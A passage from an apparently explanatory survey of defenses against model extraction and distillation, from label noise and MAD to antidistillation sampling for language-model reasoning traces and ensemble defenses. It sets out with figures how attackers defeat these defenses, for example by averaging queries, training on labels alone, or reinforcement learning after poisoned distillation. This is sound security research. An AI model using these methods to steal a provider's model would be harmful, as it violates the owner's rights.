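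According to *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023), BDPL can't withstand this attack without its stored answers. The stored answers help only when an input is repeated exactly, so an attacker could change one feature in the sixth decimal place and get a new random answer. The owner could round all inputs before looking them up, but the attacker could then make slightly larger changes.

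Yan's group instead proposed a system that estimates how much each client has learned about the model and adds more noise as this amount grows. Honest users who query the model most would therefore get the least reliable answers.

### How BDPL performed

Zheng and colleagues tested BDPL on two data sets, one for classifying mushrooms as edible or poisonous and one for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each. The attacker used line search, knew the type of model and its training settings, and sent up to 20,000 queries. The features ranged from −1 to 1, Δ was 1/8 and ε was 0.01.

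Once the attacker had sent at least 5,000 queries, BDPL lowered the copy's agreement with the original model by up to 12%. This figure covers only inputs in the zone near the decision boundary, where the defense should work best. In most cases the copy stopped improving before 5,000 queries, and in the slowest cases at 15,000 to 20,000. The researchers regard this plateau as evidence of a permanent limit, but they tested only an attack that sends most of its queries to the zone where BDPL adds noise.

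They also compared BDPL with random flips spread over all queries, using the logistic regression model for mushrooms. They adjusted the number of flips until both defenses gave the same overall agreement. Inside the zone, the copy's agreement was 5% to 7% lower with BDPL, so concentrating the noise helped hide the boundary.

The width of the zone mattered more than the amount of noise in it. Widening the zone from 1/64 to 1/8 reduced the copy's agreement by up to 12%, while lowering ε from 0.64 to 0.01 reduced it by at most 4%. A wider zone is a problem for honest clients because it contains more of their queries.

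With the widest zone and the most noise, the API left over 80% of answers unaltered for three of the four models, but not for the logistic regression that predicted income. If an API flips 46.5% of the labels in the zone and 20% of all labels, about 43% of its queries are in the zone. Most milder settings left more than 90% of answers unaltered.

These averages don't show how unevenly the defense affects clients. A client whose mushroom is far from the boundary always gets the model's true answer, while one with a borderline mushroom gets a nearly random answer. Asking again doesn't help, because the API returns the stored answer. The API also can't warn the client that the answer may be false without revealing to attackers where the zone is. The original model probably makes more mistakes near the boundary too, but a client who received its confidence score would at least know to be careful.

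### Random label flips and active learning

The simplest way to add noise to labels is to flip each one with the same probability, regardless of where the query lies. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019) showed why this fails in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*. Active learning algorithms choose which inputs an expert should label, and Tramèr's group had already drawn on them for adaptive retraining. If a prediction API supplies the labels instead of an expert, the same algorithms become extraction attacks.

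Among forms of active learning, model extraction is closest to query synthesis, in which the algorithm can invent its own inputs. If a query synthesis algorithm can learn any model of a certain type to within a given error using q labels, an attacker can extract any model of that type to within the same error using q queries. Advances that reduce the number of labels needed therefore also reduce the number of queries an attacker needs.

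The researchers tried this on linear classifiers that returned only labels. They measured error as the distance between the original and copied weight vectors, each scaled to unit length. For a digit classifier with 64 features, an existing active learning algorithm reached an error of 0.0001 with 900 queries, which cost $0.09 at Amazon's price. The line search method of Lowd and Meek used 1,879 queries and ended with an error of 0.665.

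Active learning also has an extensive theory of experts who make mistakes, and an API that flips labels is just such an expert. Suppose it flips each label independently with probability ρ, which is less than ½. The attacker can repeat every query and take the majority answer. Chandrasekaran's group proved that the attack then succeeds with probability 1 − 2δ if the total number of queries is

8 / (1 − 2ρ)² · q · ln(q/δ)

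The important factor in the formula is 1/(1 − 2ρ)², where 1 − 2ρ is the gap between the shares of true and false answers. When the gap halves, the attacker needs four times as many repeats to detect it. The table applies the formula to an attack that needs 900 queries without noise, with a 98% chance of success.

| Labels flipped | 1/(1 − 2ρ)² | Repeats of each query | Total queries | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
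| 10% | 1.6 | 143 | 128,000 | $13 |
| 25% | 4 | 365 | 329,000 | $33 |
| 40% | 25 | 2,282 | 2.1 million | $205 |
| 49% | 2,500 | 228,000 | 205 million | $20,500 |

The formula gives a number of queries that is guaranteed to be enough, but better algorithms need far fewer. With 40% of labels flipped, an algorithm designed for noisy labels extracted the digit classifier with 36,546 queries. The noise raised the attacker's bill from $0.09 to $3.65, but it would also have made two of every five answers to honest clients wrong. If 50% of labels are flipped, a two-class model's answers contain no information.

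With more classes, wrong answers may not protect the model even when they are the majority. If an API with ten classes gives a randomly chosen wrong label 60% of the time, the true label still appears in 40% of answers and each wrong label in about 7%.

Storing answers prevents attackers from taking a majority vote over repeats of the same query, but they can still average over different queries. For a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin, the attacker sends random points from all directions, multiplies each by its label (+1 or −1) and averages the results. Multiplying by −1 moves each point on the negative side to the opposite point on the positive side, so the expected average has the same direction as the weights. Randomly flipping each label with probability ρ multiplies the expected average by 1 − 2ρ, which shortens it but doesn't change its direction.

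Chandrasekaran and colleagues used a version of this method against noise that depended on the query. The defense, which Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had proposed in 2014, answered each query with a slightly different linear classifier, drawn at random. These classifiers gave the same label to points far from the boundary but nearly random labels to points close to it. The active learning attacks failed because they sent most of their queries close to the boundary. Averaging over random points succeeded, with up to 10,000 queries ($1) needed for an error of about 0.1 and about ten million ($1,000) for an error of 0.001.

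The researchers did not test BDPL, but the same method should work against it when the model is linear and the noise is equally strong on both sides of the boundary. They still considered noise that depends on the query the most promising direction for defenses, and suspected that model owners would have to give up some accuracy to prevent extraction.

For deep networks, the evidence on random noise is mixed. Lee and colleagues added uniform random noise to the confidence scores of their digit classifier until its labels matched the original model's only 60% of the time. A copy trained on the noisy scores still reached 98% agreement, presumably because the errors canceled out during training. When the same type of noise left 56% of the clothing classifier's labels matching, the copy's agreement fell to 9%. An owner can't predict from these results how much protection the noise will provide,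 but in both cases it made the API nearly useless to honest clients.

### Differential privacy for training data

The name BDPL can suggest that ordinary differential privacy also prevents extraction. Differential privacy protects the people whose records are in the training data. It requires adding randomness to the training so that including or removing one person's record barely changes the probability of any resulting model. Formally, if D and D′ are data sets that differ in one record, and T is any set of possible models, then

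Pr[training on D gives a model in T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[training on D′ gives a model in T]

Someone who sees the finished model can therefore learn little about whether a particular person's record was used, but the definition doesn't limit what a client can learn about the model.

Tramèr's group illustrated this with an extreme example, a training procedure for logistic regression that ignores the data and sets all the weights w and the constant β to zero. The procedure is perfectly private because its result is the same whatever the records contain. Yet the API returns a score of 0.5 for every input x, which gives the attacker the equation w·x + β = 0. With d features, the attacker can use d + 1 suitable queries to prove that every parameter is zero, and so extract the entire model without learning anything about the training data.

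The same is true of a useful private model, because the randomness enters during training and the model is then a fixed function that answers queries consistently. Tramèr's group suggested protecting the parameters instead, so that a query wouldn't let a client distinguish between two models with nearly the same parameters. They left open how to do this and how much noise it would take. BDPL uses the mathematics of differential privacy for a related purpose, but it protects the position of the decision boundary rather than the parameters.

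Orekondy and colleagues tested whether private training might still hinder extraction in practice. They used DP-SGD, a standard method that adds noise to each parameter update during training. To push the copy's accuracy below 70%, they had to add so much noise that the API's own accuracy fell by a reported 39%. The reported loss was 56.4% with random noise in the scores and about 1% with their own method, which chooses noise to disrupt the copy's training.

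## Choosing the noise that most misleads the copy's training

The main difference between a client and an attacker is that the client only reads the scores, while the attacker trains on them. Reverse sigmoid changes every prediction by the same formula, and random noise is undirected, so neither method exploits this difference. In their 2020 work on prediction poisoning, Orekondy and colleagues estimated how each possible answer would affect the attacker's training, so that the API could return scores chosen to mislead it. They called the method MAD, short for maximizing angular deviation.

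### How one answer moves the copy

To train on one image, the attacker compares the copy's scores with those from the API and shifts every parameter slightly to reduce the mismatch. The direction of this shift is the negative gradient of the mismatch, called the example's gradient here for short. It has one number per parameter, so for a network with 100 million parameters it is a direction in a space of 100 million dimensions.

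The formula for the mismatch shows how much influence the owner has over this arrow. Let ỹₖ be the score that the API returns for class k, fₖ the copy's own score for that class, and w the copy's parameters. The mismatch is the cross-entropy, L = −Σ ỹₖ ln fₖ. The returned scores are fixed numbers that don't depend on w, so the direction of the shift is

a = −∇L = Σ ỹₖ ∇ln fₖ = Σ ỹₖ gₖ

where ∇ stands for the rates of change with respect to all the parameters. The class gradient gₖ = ∇ln fₖ is the direction that raises the copy's log-score for class k the fastest. The shift is therefore an average of the class gradients, weighted by the returned scores. The owner can't change the class gradients but can choose the weights.

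Let u = Σ yₖ gₖ be the direction the copy would take if the API returned the true scores yₖ. MAD searches for returned scores that maximize the angle θ between a and u. The paper's objective is 2(1 − cos θ), the squared distance between a and u after both are scaled to length one. A small step at angle θ to u reduces the mismatch with the true scores by cos θ times as much as an equally long step along u. At 60 degrees, a step makes half the progress, and beyond 90 degrees it makes the copy worse.

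The returned scores have to satisfy two constraints, or three in a variant called MAD-argmax:

- They can't be negative, and they sum to one.
- The sum of their absolute differences from the true scores is at most ε, a budget between 0 and 2 that the owner chooses.
- In MAD-argmax, the top label stays the same.

### A worked example

Suppose the true scores for a picture are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the copy has only two parameters. The class gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). The true direction is 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 1) + 0.1 × (−1, −1) = (0.6, 0.1).

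MAD first considers the extreme answers, or corners, which give one class all the probability:

| Answer | Direction of the shift | Angle from the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 9° |
| (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1) | 81° |
| (0, 0, 1) | (−1, −1) | 144° |

The third class gives the largest angle, so MAD moves the scores toward (0, 0, 1) as far as the budget allows. The distance to that point is 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.8, so a budget of 0.6 covers a third of it and a budget of 0.9 covers half.

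| Budget | Returned scores | Direction of the shift | Angle from the true direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | (0.467, 0.133, 0.4) | (0.067, −0.267) | 85° |
| 0.9 | (0.35, 0.1, 0.55) | (−0.2, −0.45) | 123° |

With a budget of 0.6, training on this example barely improves the copy, even though the top label is still correct. With a budget of 0.9, training on it harms the copy, but honest clients also get the wrong label, as they do with any budget above 0.675.

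The step toward the corner is the smaller of 1 and the budget divided by the distance. The limit of 1 stops a large budget from pushing the scores past the corner. The paper's pseudocode has "max" instead of "min", evidently by mistake. Taken literally, it would return (0, 0, 1) in the example, a change three times the budget of 0.6.

Orekondy's group searched the corners because standard optimization methods often found poor solutions. The angle is zero at the true scores and can grow in every direction from there, so the result depends heavily on where the search starts. They took the idea from a theorem that a convex function on a region of this kind reaches its maximum at a corner, but the angle objective isn't convex, so searching the corners is only a heuristic.

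MAD-argmax searches only scores that keep the top label, a smaller region with more corners. At each corner, the top class shares the probability equally with some set of other classes, or with none. There are four corners with three classes, 512 with ten, and about 8 × 10⁵⁹ for a bird classifier with 200 classes, which is too many to check.

### A stand-in for the attacker's model

The class gradients depend on the copy's parameters, which the owner can't see and which change at every training step. MAD therefore computes them on a stand-in network that the owner keeps for this purpose. Orekondy and colleagues found that the stand-in's architecture mattered little. A VGG-16 stand-in still protected a CIFAR10 classifier when the copy used one of two other common architectures.

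The stand-in's parameters mattered much more. The researchers compared a randomly initialized network with three that they had trained to about 25%, 50% and 75% accuracy, and the random one gave the best protection. They suspected that a network with large errors provides a better gradient signal. The math offers some support for this. When the class gradients gₖ are weighted by the stand-in's own scores fₖ, they cancel out exactly, because Σ fₖ gₖ = Σ ∇fₖ and the scores always sum to one. When a well-trained stand-in nearly agrees with the victim, the true gradient is therefore close to zero, and its direction is a poor guide to how another network would learn.

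Computing one gradient per class also makes MAD slow, because the API has to work backward through the stand-in once per class for every query. The table shows the average time per prediction, in milliseconds, on an NVIDIA graphics processor.

| Victim's data set | Classes | Undefended | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0.9 | 6.5 |
| CIFAR10 | 10 | 1.9 | 8.6 |
| CIFAR100 | 100 | 2.2 | 69.3 |
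| CUB200 | 200 | 4.5 | 446.9 |
| Caltech256 | 256 | 4.9 | 816.0 |

Clients might not notice a delay of 0.8 seconds, but the owner would pay for about 165 times as much computing time per prediction. A smaller stand-in reduced the time for Caltech256 to 0.3 seconds.

### Results against Knockoff Nets and seed attacks

Orekondy's group tested MAD on the six victims and four attacks described earlier. On MNIST, MAD reduced the API's accuracy by less than one point, while the Knockoff Nets copy's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 69.8%. The accuracy of the copy made by JB-top3, one of the seed attacks, fell from 87.3% to 35.7%. On CUB200, MAD reduced the API's accuracy by two points, and the Knockoff Nets copy's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9%.

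Returning only the label had also reduced the bird copy's accuracy to about 42%, without making any of the API's labels wrong. MAD therefore has an advantage there only if its distorted scores are still useful to clients. On MNIST, where withholding scores achieves very little, MAD weakened the copy much more than returning only the label did.

According to the abstract, the defense multiplied the attacker's error rate by up to 85. Such factors are larger when the initial error is small. In the MNIST result above, the copy's error rose from 0.9% to 30.2%, a factor of 34.

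At the same level of protection, MAD usually distorted the scores less than reverse sigmoid or random noise. MAD needed a distance of 0.95 from the true scores to bring the MNIST copy below 80% accuracy, while the other two needed about 1.5. MAD-argmax also returned more informative scores than reverse sigmoid. At a distance of 1.0, its scores on MNIST had an average entropy of 1.79 bits, compared with 3.02 for reverse sigmoid.

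A distance of 0.95 is still large. Suppose the true scores are (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). With a budget of 0.95 and the third class as the chosen corner, the API returns about (0.51, 0.005, 0.485). The label is correct, but a nearly certain prediction now looks like a near tie between two classes. As with reverse sigmoid, a client would get closer to the true scores by giving the returned label a score of 1 and the other classes 0, which is a distance of only 0.04.

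The same arithmetic helps explain why the API's accuracy held up so well. For this confident prediction, the label changes only when the budget exceeds 0.975, but for scores of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) it changes at about 0.13. With a budget just below 1, MAD leaves most confident labels alone and changes many uncertain ones. Honest clients of a good digit classifier mostly send images it classifies confidently. An attacker who sends unrelated images probably gets more uncertain predictions, and so more wrong labels.

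### Is the gradient really what matters?

Two simplified versions of MAD tested whether the gradients help. The first picked a corner at random and did poorly. The second ignored the gradients and maximized the angle between the true and returned lists of scores, which amounts to moving probability toward the least likely class. It did slightly better, and the full method outperformed both. The direction of the noise evidently matters, even when the owner has to estimate it with a random network.

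Orekondy and colleagues also measured how far MAD turned the gradient in a CIFAR10 experiment where the defense had the copy's exact parameters at every step of training. MAD turned the gradient by an average of 24.9 degrees at distances of 0.95 to 0.99. They considered these distances usable because the API's accuracy stayed within 10% of its original level. With the maximum budget of 2, the average was 114.7 degrees, and training made the copy worse.

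In a more realistic test without access to the copy's parameters, the average angle fell to 76.5 degrees at the maximum budget. At a budget of 1.0, it was between 34.5 and 37.8 degrees on three data sets. These angles are larger than the 24.9 degrees above, but the researchers also trained the copies differently, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable.

An angle of 24.9 degrees has a cosine of 0.91, so each step makes about 91% of the progress it should, and an attacker could make up for that by training about 10% longer. Slower learning therefore can't explain a 29-point drop in accuracy like the one on MNIST. The copy more likely loses accuracy because it learns to reproduce the false scores and, in full MAD, some false labels.

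### What survives when the attacker ignores the scores

The researchers tried to get around the defense on CIFAR10 by switching the attacker to other network designs, using different training algorithms, or sending each image several times, with and without random cropping and mirroring. None of this helped much. With a fixed stand-in, an identical query always gets the same answer.

The attacker's best strategy was again to train on the top label alone, which defeated MAD-argmax as completely as it had defeated reverse sigmoid. Full MAD still lowered the copy's accuracy by nine points because some of the labels it returned were wrong, but those wrong labels also harm honest clients. If the attacker ignores the scores, choosing them carefully protects the model no better than withholding them.

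### Gradient redirection

Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, replaced the angle with a simpler objective. The owner picks a target direction z and returns scores that push the copy as far as possible along it. The push is the inner product of a and z, which equals Σ ỹₖ (gₖ · z), so each class now has a fixed value, gₖ · z. The owner moves probability from the classes with the lowest values to the class with the highest, and stops when the amount moved reaches half the budget, because each unit counts toward the distance once where it leaves and once where it arrives. Mazeika and colleagues proved that this rule always finds the best solution.

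In the earlier example, let the target z be (−0.6, −0.1), the opposite of the true direction. The three classes then have values of −0.6, −0.1 and 0.7. With a budget of 0.6, the rule moves 0.3 of probability from the first class to the third and returns (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). The copy now moves in the direction (0, −0.2), which is 99 degrees from the true one. MAD turned it only 85 degrees with the same budget, because moving toward a corner takes probability from every other class. That includes the second class, whose gradient was almost at right angles to the true direction. In Mazeika and colleagues' experiments, the new method also turned the gradient further than MAD did, although it doesn't maximize the angle directly.

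It also avoids computing a separate gradient for every class. Running the calculation backward twice gives all the values gₖ · z at once and takes about as much computation as three extra predictions by the stand-in. On the bird classifier, this took 0.42 seconds per query, compared with 2.66 seconds for MAD on the same hardware.

The full defense, called GRAD², uses the same target for every query, a direction that pushes all the copy's parameters upward by equal amounts. This direction has no connection to the task, but because it stays constant, the pushes from different queries add up. If the API instead opposes the true gradient of each example separately, the push from one picture may cancel the push from another. The constant target gave clearly better protection.

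Mazeika's group also challenged MAD's finding about random stand-ins. They found that noise designed for a random network worked very poorly on an actual copy. Noise designed for stand-ins trained on the attacker's queries worked much better, particularly when the researchers stopped the stand-ins' training early. They suggested that Orekondy's group had reached the opposite conclusion because it trained its stand-ins on the victim's training data.

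The next table shows the copies' error rates when the attacker sent photographs of the kinds of things the victim recognizes. The defenses had to stay within one of two limits: one extra point of error for the API, or an average distance of 0.5 from the true scores.

| Victim | Budget | No defense | Random noise | MAD | GRAD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 point | 9.0% | 9.8% | 12.6% | 16.4% |
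| CIFAR-10 | distance 0.5 | 9.0% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 point | 35.5% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 43.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | distance 0.5 | 35.5% | 38.5% | 42.6% | 44.1% |
| CUB200 | 1 point | 40.3% | 48.5% | 49.6% | 54.1% |
| CUB200 | distance 0.5 | 40.3% | 50.7% | 51.7% | 55.6% |

MAD did little better than random noise on the bird classifier, and at a distance of 0.5 it hardly affected the CIFAR-10 copy. GRAD² did better in every row, but the copy of the CIFAR-10 classifier still classified about 84% of inputs correctly. At a distance of 0.1, none of the defenses raised that copy's error by more than half a percentage point.

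The researchers also gave GRAD² an advantage that a real API might not have by training the stand-in on all the attacker's queries before returning any answers. An owner who receives queries one at a time, mixed with those of thousands of other clients, would have to keep retraining the stand-in on everyone's queries. Copies trained only on labels were mostly less accurate than those trained on the altered scores, but they lost less accuracy as the owner strengthened the defense.

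### Poisoning text instead of scores

A service that returns only text has no scores to add noise to, so it has to change the words. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, adapted MAD to this situation. A translation system chooses each word or part of a word from a vocabulary of 5,000 to 50,000, too many to compute a gradient for each. Their defense instead generated 100 alternative translations, discarded those that differed too much from the original, and returned the one whose gradient made the largest angle with the original's. Because the defender can't inspect the copy, the defense averaged over ten stand-ins for it, saved at different stages of training.

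BLEU scores translation quality from 0 to 100 based on how many phrases a translation shares with a human one. With the defense, the original system's score fell from 34.6 to 33.8, and the copy's fell from 34.5 to 32.7. The copy lost more than the original, but a customer would hardly notice the 1.1-point gap between the two. The defense also required the owner to generate and evaluate 100 translations for every sentence.

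Interest in the idea grew again when companies began to sell models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because these reasoning traces are excellent training material. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) alters the traces one token (a word or part of one) at a time. Like gradient redirection, it gives each possible next token a value, gₖ · z, where z is the direction that most increases the stand-in's errors on a set of test problems. The model then chooses tokens that are both likely and harmful to train on.

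A shortcut makes this practical even for a huge vocabulary. The owner saves a second version of the stand-in, with its parameters shifted slightly in the harmful direction z. For each new token, both versions predict what comes next. If the shifted version assigns a token a higher probability than the original does, training on that token would push a copy toward the same damage. Two extra predictions by a small model provide the values for the entire vocabulary.

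On math problems, Savani and colleagues could make the traces so harmful that training on them left the copy, usually called a student in this field, worse than it was before. The defended model still solved 70% of the problems at that setting. With ordinary randomness, its accuracy had to drop to 20% to harm the student as much.

The defense made the traces harder to read. At a setting with 82% accuracy, the reasoning in a sample trace was sound apart from a few stray words. At 71%, one trace began with the word "fiber" repeated and a refusal to help with sales calculations, followed by a correct solution to the problem. At 28%, much of the text was gibberish in several languages. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) also reports sudden switches of language and proposes a method that produces cleaner traces. Another approach is to rewrite the finished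 trace. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to reduce a student's accuracy on a general knowledge test to about 10%, close to random guessing.

Most of these results assume that the attacker trains on every answer as if it were genuine. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, to test antidistillation sampling on a student that gives more weight to useful traces. During training, the student checks whether following each trace's gradient would reduce errors on other problems, which is essentially the owner's calculation in reverse.

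| Defense | Defended model | Student, all traces equal | Student, useful traces weighted | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.0× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Product of Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Product of Experts, the researchers' own defense, requires less computation and mixes the model's predictions with those of a weaker one. Against the student that weighted its traces, antidistillation sampling lowered both the owner's and the attacker's accuracy by five points. Allouah and colleagues point out that such an attacker could recover at least this much, because the student only reweighted traces it already had.

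Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, found that attackers could recover most of the student's lost accuracy by sending more queries when the defense was set to a mild level. When the API also let attackers supply the beginning of the model's answer, they recovered nearly all of it at settings that kept the model useful.

The damage may also be temporary. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained students further with reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and learns from its correct answers. Students first trained on mildly poisoned traces caught up with those first trained on clean ones. Even this mild poisoning lowered the defended model's own performance by 10% to 30%. The students were small, but developers routinely use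 reinforcement learning after training on traces, so a test that stops before that step probably overstates the protection.

Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, removed the need for a stand-in. Their defense shifts the model's internal activations so that it reasons in an unhelpful style, for example by digressing into an unrelated problem, starting down a wrong path or using dense jargon. The style varies between requests, which makes it harder for the attacker to recognize and filter out. Answers mostly stay correct, and the method adds little computing time. However, only suspected attackers receive these answers, and the researchers assume that a detector has already identified them. Any customer the detector flagged by mistake would also receive the unhelpful reasoning.

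## Giving wrong answers only to unfamiliar queries

An owner can also use a detector to return accurate scores for familiar inputs and false ones for the rest. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2020) called their version Adaptive Misinformation (AM) in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*. The API checks each query separately, so a Sybil attack doesn't help.

The defense assumes that attackers lack data like the victim's. Kariyappa and Qureshi trained a CIFAR-10 classifier and recorded its highest confidence score for each ordinary test image, each CIFAR-100 photograph from a Knockoff Nets attack, and each altered image from a seed attack. These scores were mostly high for the test images and lower for the attackers' images. The researchers conclude that existing attacks "invariably" send out-of-distribution inputs, which is a little too strong because seed attacks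 begin with real examples.

### How the API chooses an answer

The owner trains two models. The main one, f, does the real classification. Ordinary training can leave a classifier highly confident about a picture that fits none of its classes, so the owner also shows it unrelated images and trains it to give every class the same score for them. This technique, called outlier exposure, minimizes

average of L(f(x), y) over training images + λ · average of L(f(x′), u) over unrelated images

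where L is the cross-entropy, y the correct label, u a list of equal scores and λ the weight of the second goal. For digits and clothing, the unrelated images were handwritten Japanese characters. For CIFAR-10 they came from ImageNet, and for a classifier of 17 kinds of flowers they were indoor scenes.

The second model supplies the wrong answers. The owner trains it on the victim's labeled images with the loss −ln(1 − p), where p is its score for the correct class. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 2.30, and a score of 0.02 gives a loss of only 0.02. The model therefore learns to give the correct class a low score, and it can divide the remaining probability among the other classes in any way.

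If f(x) and g(x) are the two models' scores for a query x, the API returns

(1 − α) · f(x) + α · g(x), with α = 1/(1 + e^(ν(m − τ)))

Here m is the highest score in f(x), τ is the threshold, and ν controls how abruptly the API switches between the models. Kariyappa and Qureshi set ν to 1,000. The table shows the calculation for two queries to a classifier of sparrows, finches and wrens, with τ = 0.7.

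| Step | Photograph of a sparrow | Photograph of a dog |
|---|---|---|
| Main model's scores | 0.94, 0.04, 0.02 | 0.42, 0.33, 0.25 |
| Top score minus threshold | 0.24 | −0.28 |
| α | about 10⁻¹⁰⁴ | almost exactly 1 |
| Second model's scores | 0.02, 0.58, 0.40 | 0.10, 0.15, 0.75 |
| Returned scores | 0.94, 0.04, 0.02 | 0.10, 0.15, 0.75 |

With ν this large, the API returns almost exactly one model's output unless the top score is within about 0.005 of the threshold.

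Raising τ sends more queries to the second model, which misleads more attackers and more honest clients. (The paper's text has this backward and recommends lowering τ for more security, which contradicts its own formula.)

### Adaptive Misinformation compared with MAD

Kariyappa and Qureshi attacked classifiers of digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 photographs and flowers. For the Knockoff Nets attack, they allowed 50,000 queries and drew them from related images, such as handwritten letters for the digit classifier. They report that Adaptive Misinformation (AM) lowered the copy's accuracy by up to 40% and reduced accuracy for honest clients by less than 0.5%.

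Their most striking comparison is with MAD, Orekondy and colleagues' method of choosing scores that steer the copy's training in the wrong direction. On flowers, the copy reached 63.6% accuracy with MAD and 14.3% with AM. The API was about 91% accurate with either defense and 98.2% accurate without one, so honest clients lost about seven points of accuracy, far more than the 0.5% reported in the abstract.

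When the researchers strengthened MAD further, the API's accuracy dropped to zero, but the copies of the digit and flower classifiers were still close to 50% accurate. They think this happened because MAD's altered scores are still related to the true ones. For example, if MAD changes (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.35, 0.1, 0.55), the top label is wrong, but the first class still scores higher than the second. AM discards the main model's scores for unfamiliar queries, which removes this information.

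AM did less well against seed attacks. When the attacker trained on labels alone, its results were similar to MAD's or slightly better.

However, this defense takes much less computation than MAD. The API runs each query forward once through both models, which less than doubles the computation, whereas MAD computes a separate gradient for every class. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) timed both defenses in *ModelGuard* and found a significant delay only with MAD.

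Tang's group also compared how well the defenses protect a model. The attacker sent 50,000 photographs from ImageNet or a smaller version of it, then trained a copy on either the returned scores or the labels alone. MAD could move the scores a distance of at most 1.0 from their true values and could not change the top label. The table gives the accuracy of each copy as a percentage.

| Victim's data set | No defense | MAD, scores | MAD, labels only | AM, scores | AM, labels only | API accuracy lost with AM, in points |
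|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 (objects) | 83.0 | 66.2 | 72.5 | 76.2 | 67.2 | 1.5 |
| CUB200 (birds) | 71.3 | 49.9 | 49.1 | 52.1 | 27.3 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.0 | 59.4 | 55.5 | 63.5 | 52.8 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.3 | 83.6 | 83.5 | 82.8 | 80.3 | 1.3 |

AM weakened the label-only attack because some of its labels were wrong. But on three of the four data sets, an attacker who chose whichever strategy worked better got a better copy from AM than from MAD. On those three, returning only the correct label would also have protected the model better than AM did against an attacker who trained directly on the API's answers.

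AM probably did so much worse here than in the flower experiment because the queries were more familiar. ImageNet contains many of the object classes, so the main model would have answered many of the attacker's queries truthfully.

Tang's group also tested an attacker who knows the defense and estimates the original scores from the returned ones. All four copies then came within 0.4 points of their accuracy without the defense. *QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result on CIFAR-10, where AM lowered the copy's accuracy from 87.4% to 83.2% and this attack raised it back to 86.9%. In that test, AM also reduced the API's own accuracy by 2.6 points.

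### Models that disagree about unfamiliar images

In *Protecting DNNs from Theft Using an Ensemble of Diverse Models*, Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2021) replaced the deliberately wrong model with several good ones. Their Ensemble of Diverse Models (EDM) has five classifiers, and the API sends each query to only one of them. The owner trains all five to classify the training images correctly but to disagree about unrelated images.

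EDM measures disagreement between two models using the cosine similarity of their lists of scores, which is 1 if the lists are identical and 0 if they give probability to entirely different classes. For each unrelated image, training adds a penalty of ln Σ e^s, where s is the similarity between two models' scores and the sum covers all ten pairs of models. This penalty acts most strongly to reduce similarity in the most similar pairs.

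A secret hash function, which turns each image into a number, determines which of the five models answers. For photographs, the hash function was a small network trained to read house numbers. If it classifies a picture of a dog as a "3", the API might send the query to model 4. The small network usually gives the same output for slightly different versions of a picture. With an ordinary cryptographic hash, altering a single pixel would change the output completely, and an attacker could use this to collect answers from all five models.

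Inconsistent answers harm the copy. Suppose an attacker sends a bird classifier 1,000 photographs of dogs. An ordinary classifier might label most of the brown, streaky dogs "sparrow" and most of the black ones "crow". The copy can learn these links between appearance and label, which also help it recognize real birds. With EDM, two brown dogs that look much the same might be labeled "sparrow" and "gull" because the hash sent them to different models. No feature relevant to birds explains the difference. The copy can learn a vague average or memorize the individual answers, but neither helps much with classifying birds.

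Kariyappa and colleagues tested EDM on five data sets using Knockoff Nets with up to 50,000 queries. They sent images of clothing to the digit classifier, digits to the clothing classifier and indoor scenes to the flower classifier. EDM lowered the API's accuracy by at most half a percentage point, and they set AM so that the API's accuracy was equivalent. The table shows the accuracy of the copies in percent. The "ordinary ensemble" is five models trained without the penalty for agreement.

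| Victim's data set | No defense | AM | Ordinary ensemble | EDM | EDM, attacker averages answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 90.2 | 83.5 | 88.0 | 51.3 | 72.0 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 34.8 | 27.5 | 30.1 | 15.3 | 15.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.4 | 77.2 | 84.3 | 68.5 | 63.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.0 | 51.0 | 50.4 | 41.2 | 51.0 |
| Flowers-17 | 69.9 | 27.2 | 54.8 | 30.2 | 54.8 |

EDM protected the models better than AM on every data set except flowers. The ordinary ensemble helped much less, so most of the benefit came from training the models to disagree. Ignoring the scores and training a copy only on the labels didn't help the attacker, because the labels are inconsistent too. On CIFAR-10, such a copy reached 55.0% accuracy.

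For the last column, the attacker sent five randomly rotated, shifted and recolored versions of each picture and averaged the answers, hoping to reach several of the models. Averaging recovered most of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-100 and over half of it on digits and flowers, but it didn't help on the other two data sets. The attack took five times as many queries. The researchers suggest that a detector such as PRADA might flag the groups of similar pictures.

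Running EDM takes little more computation than running one model. The hash network for CIFAR-10 adds about 2.5%. However, the owner has to train and store five models.

### Attackers with familiar images

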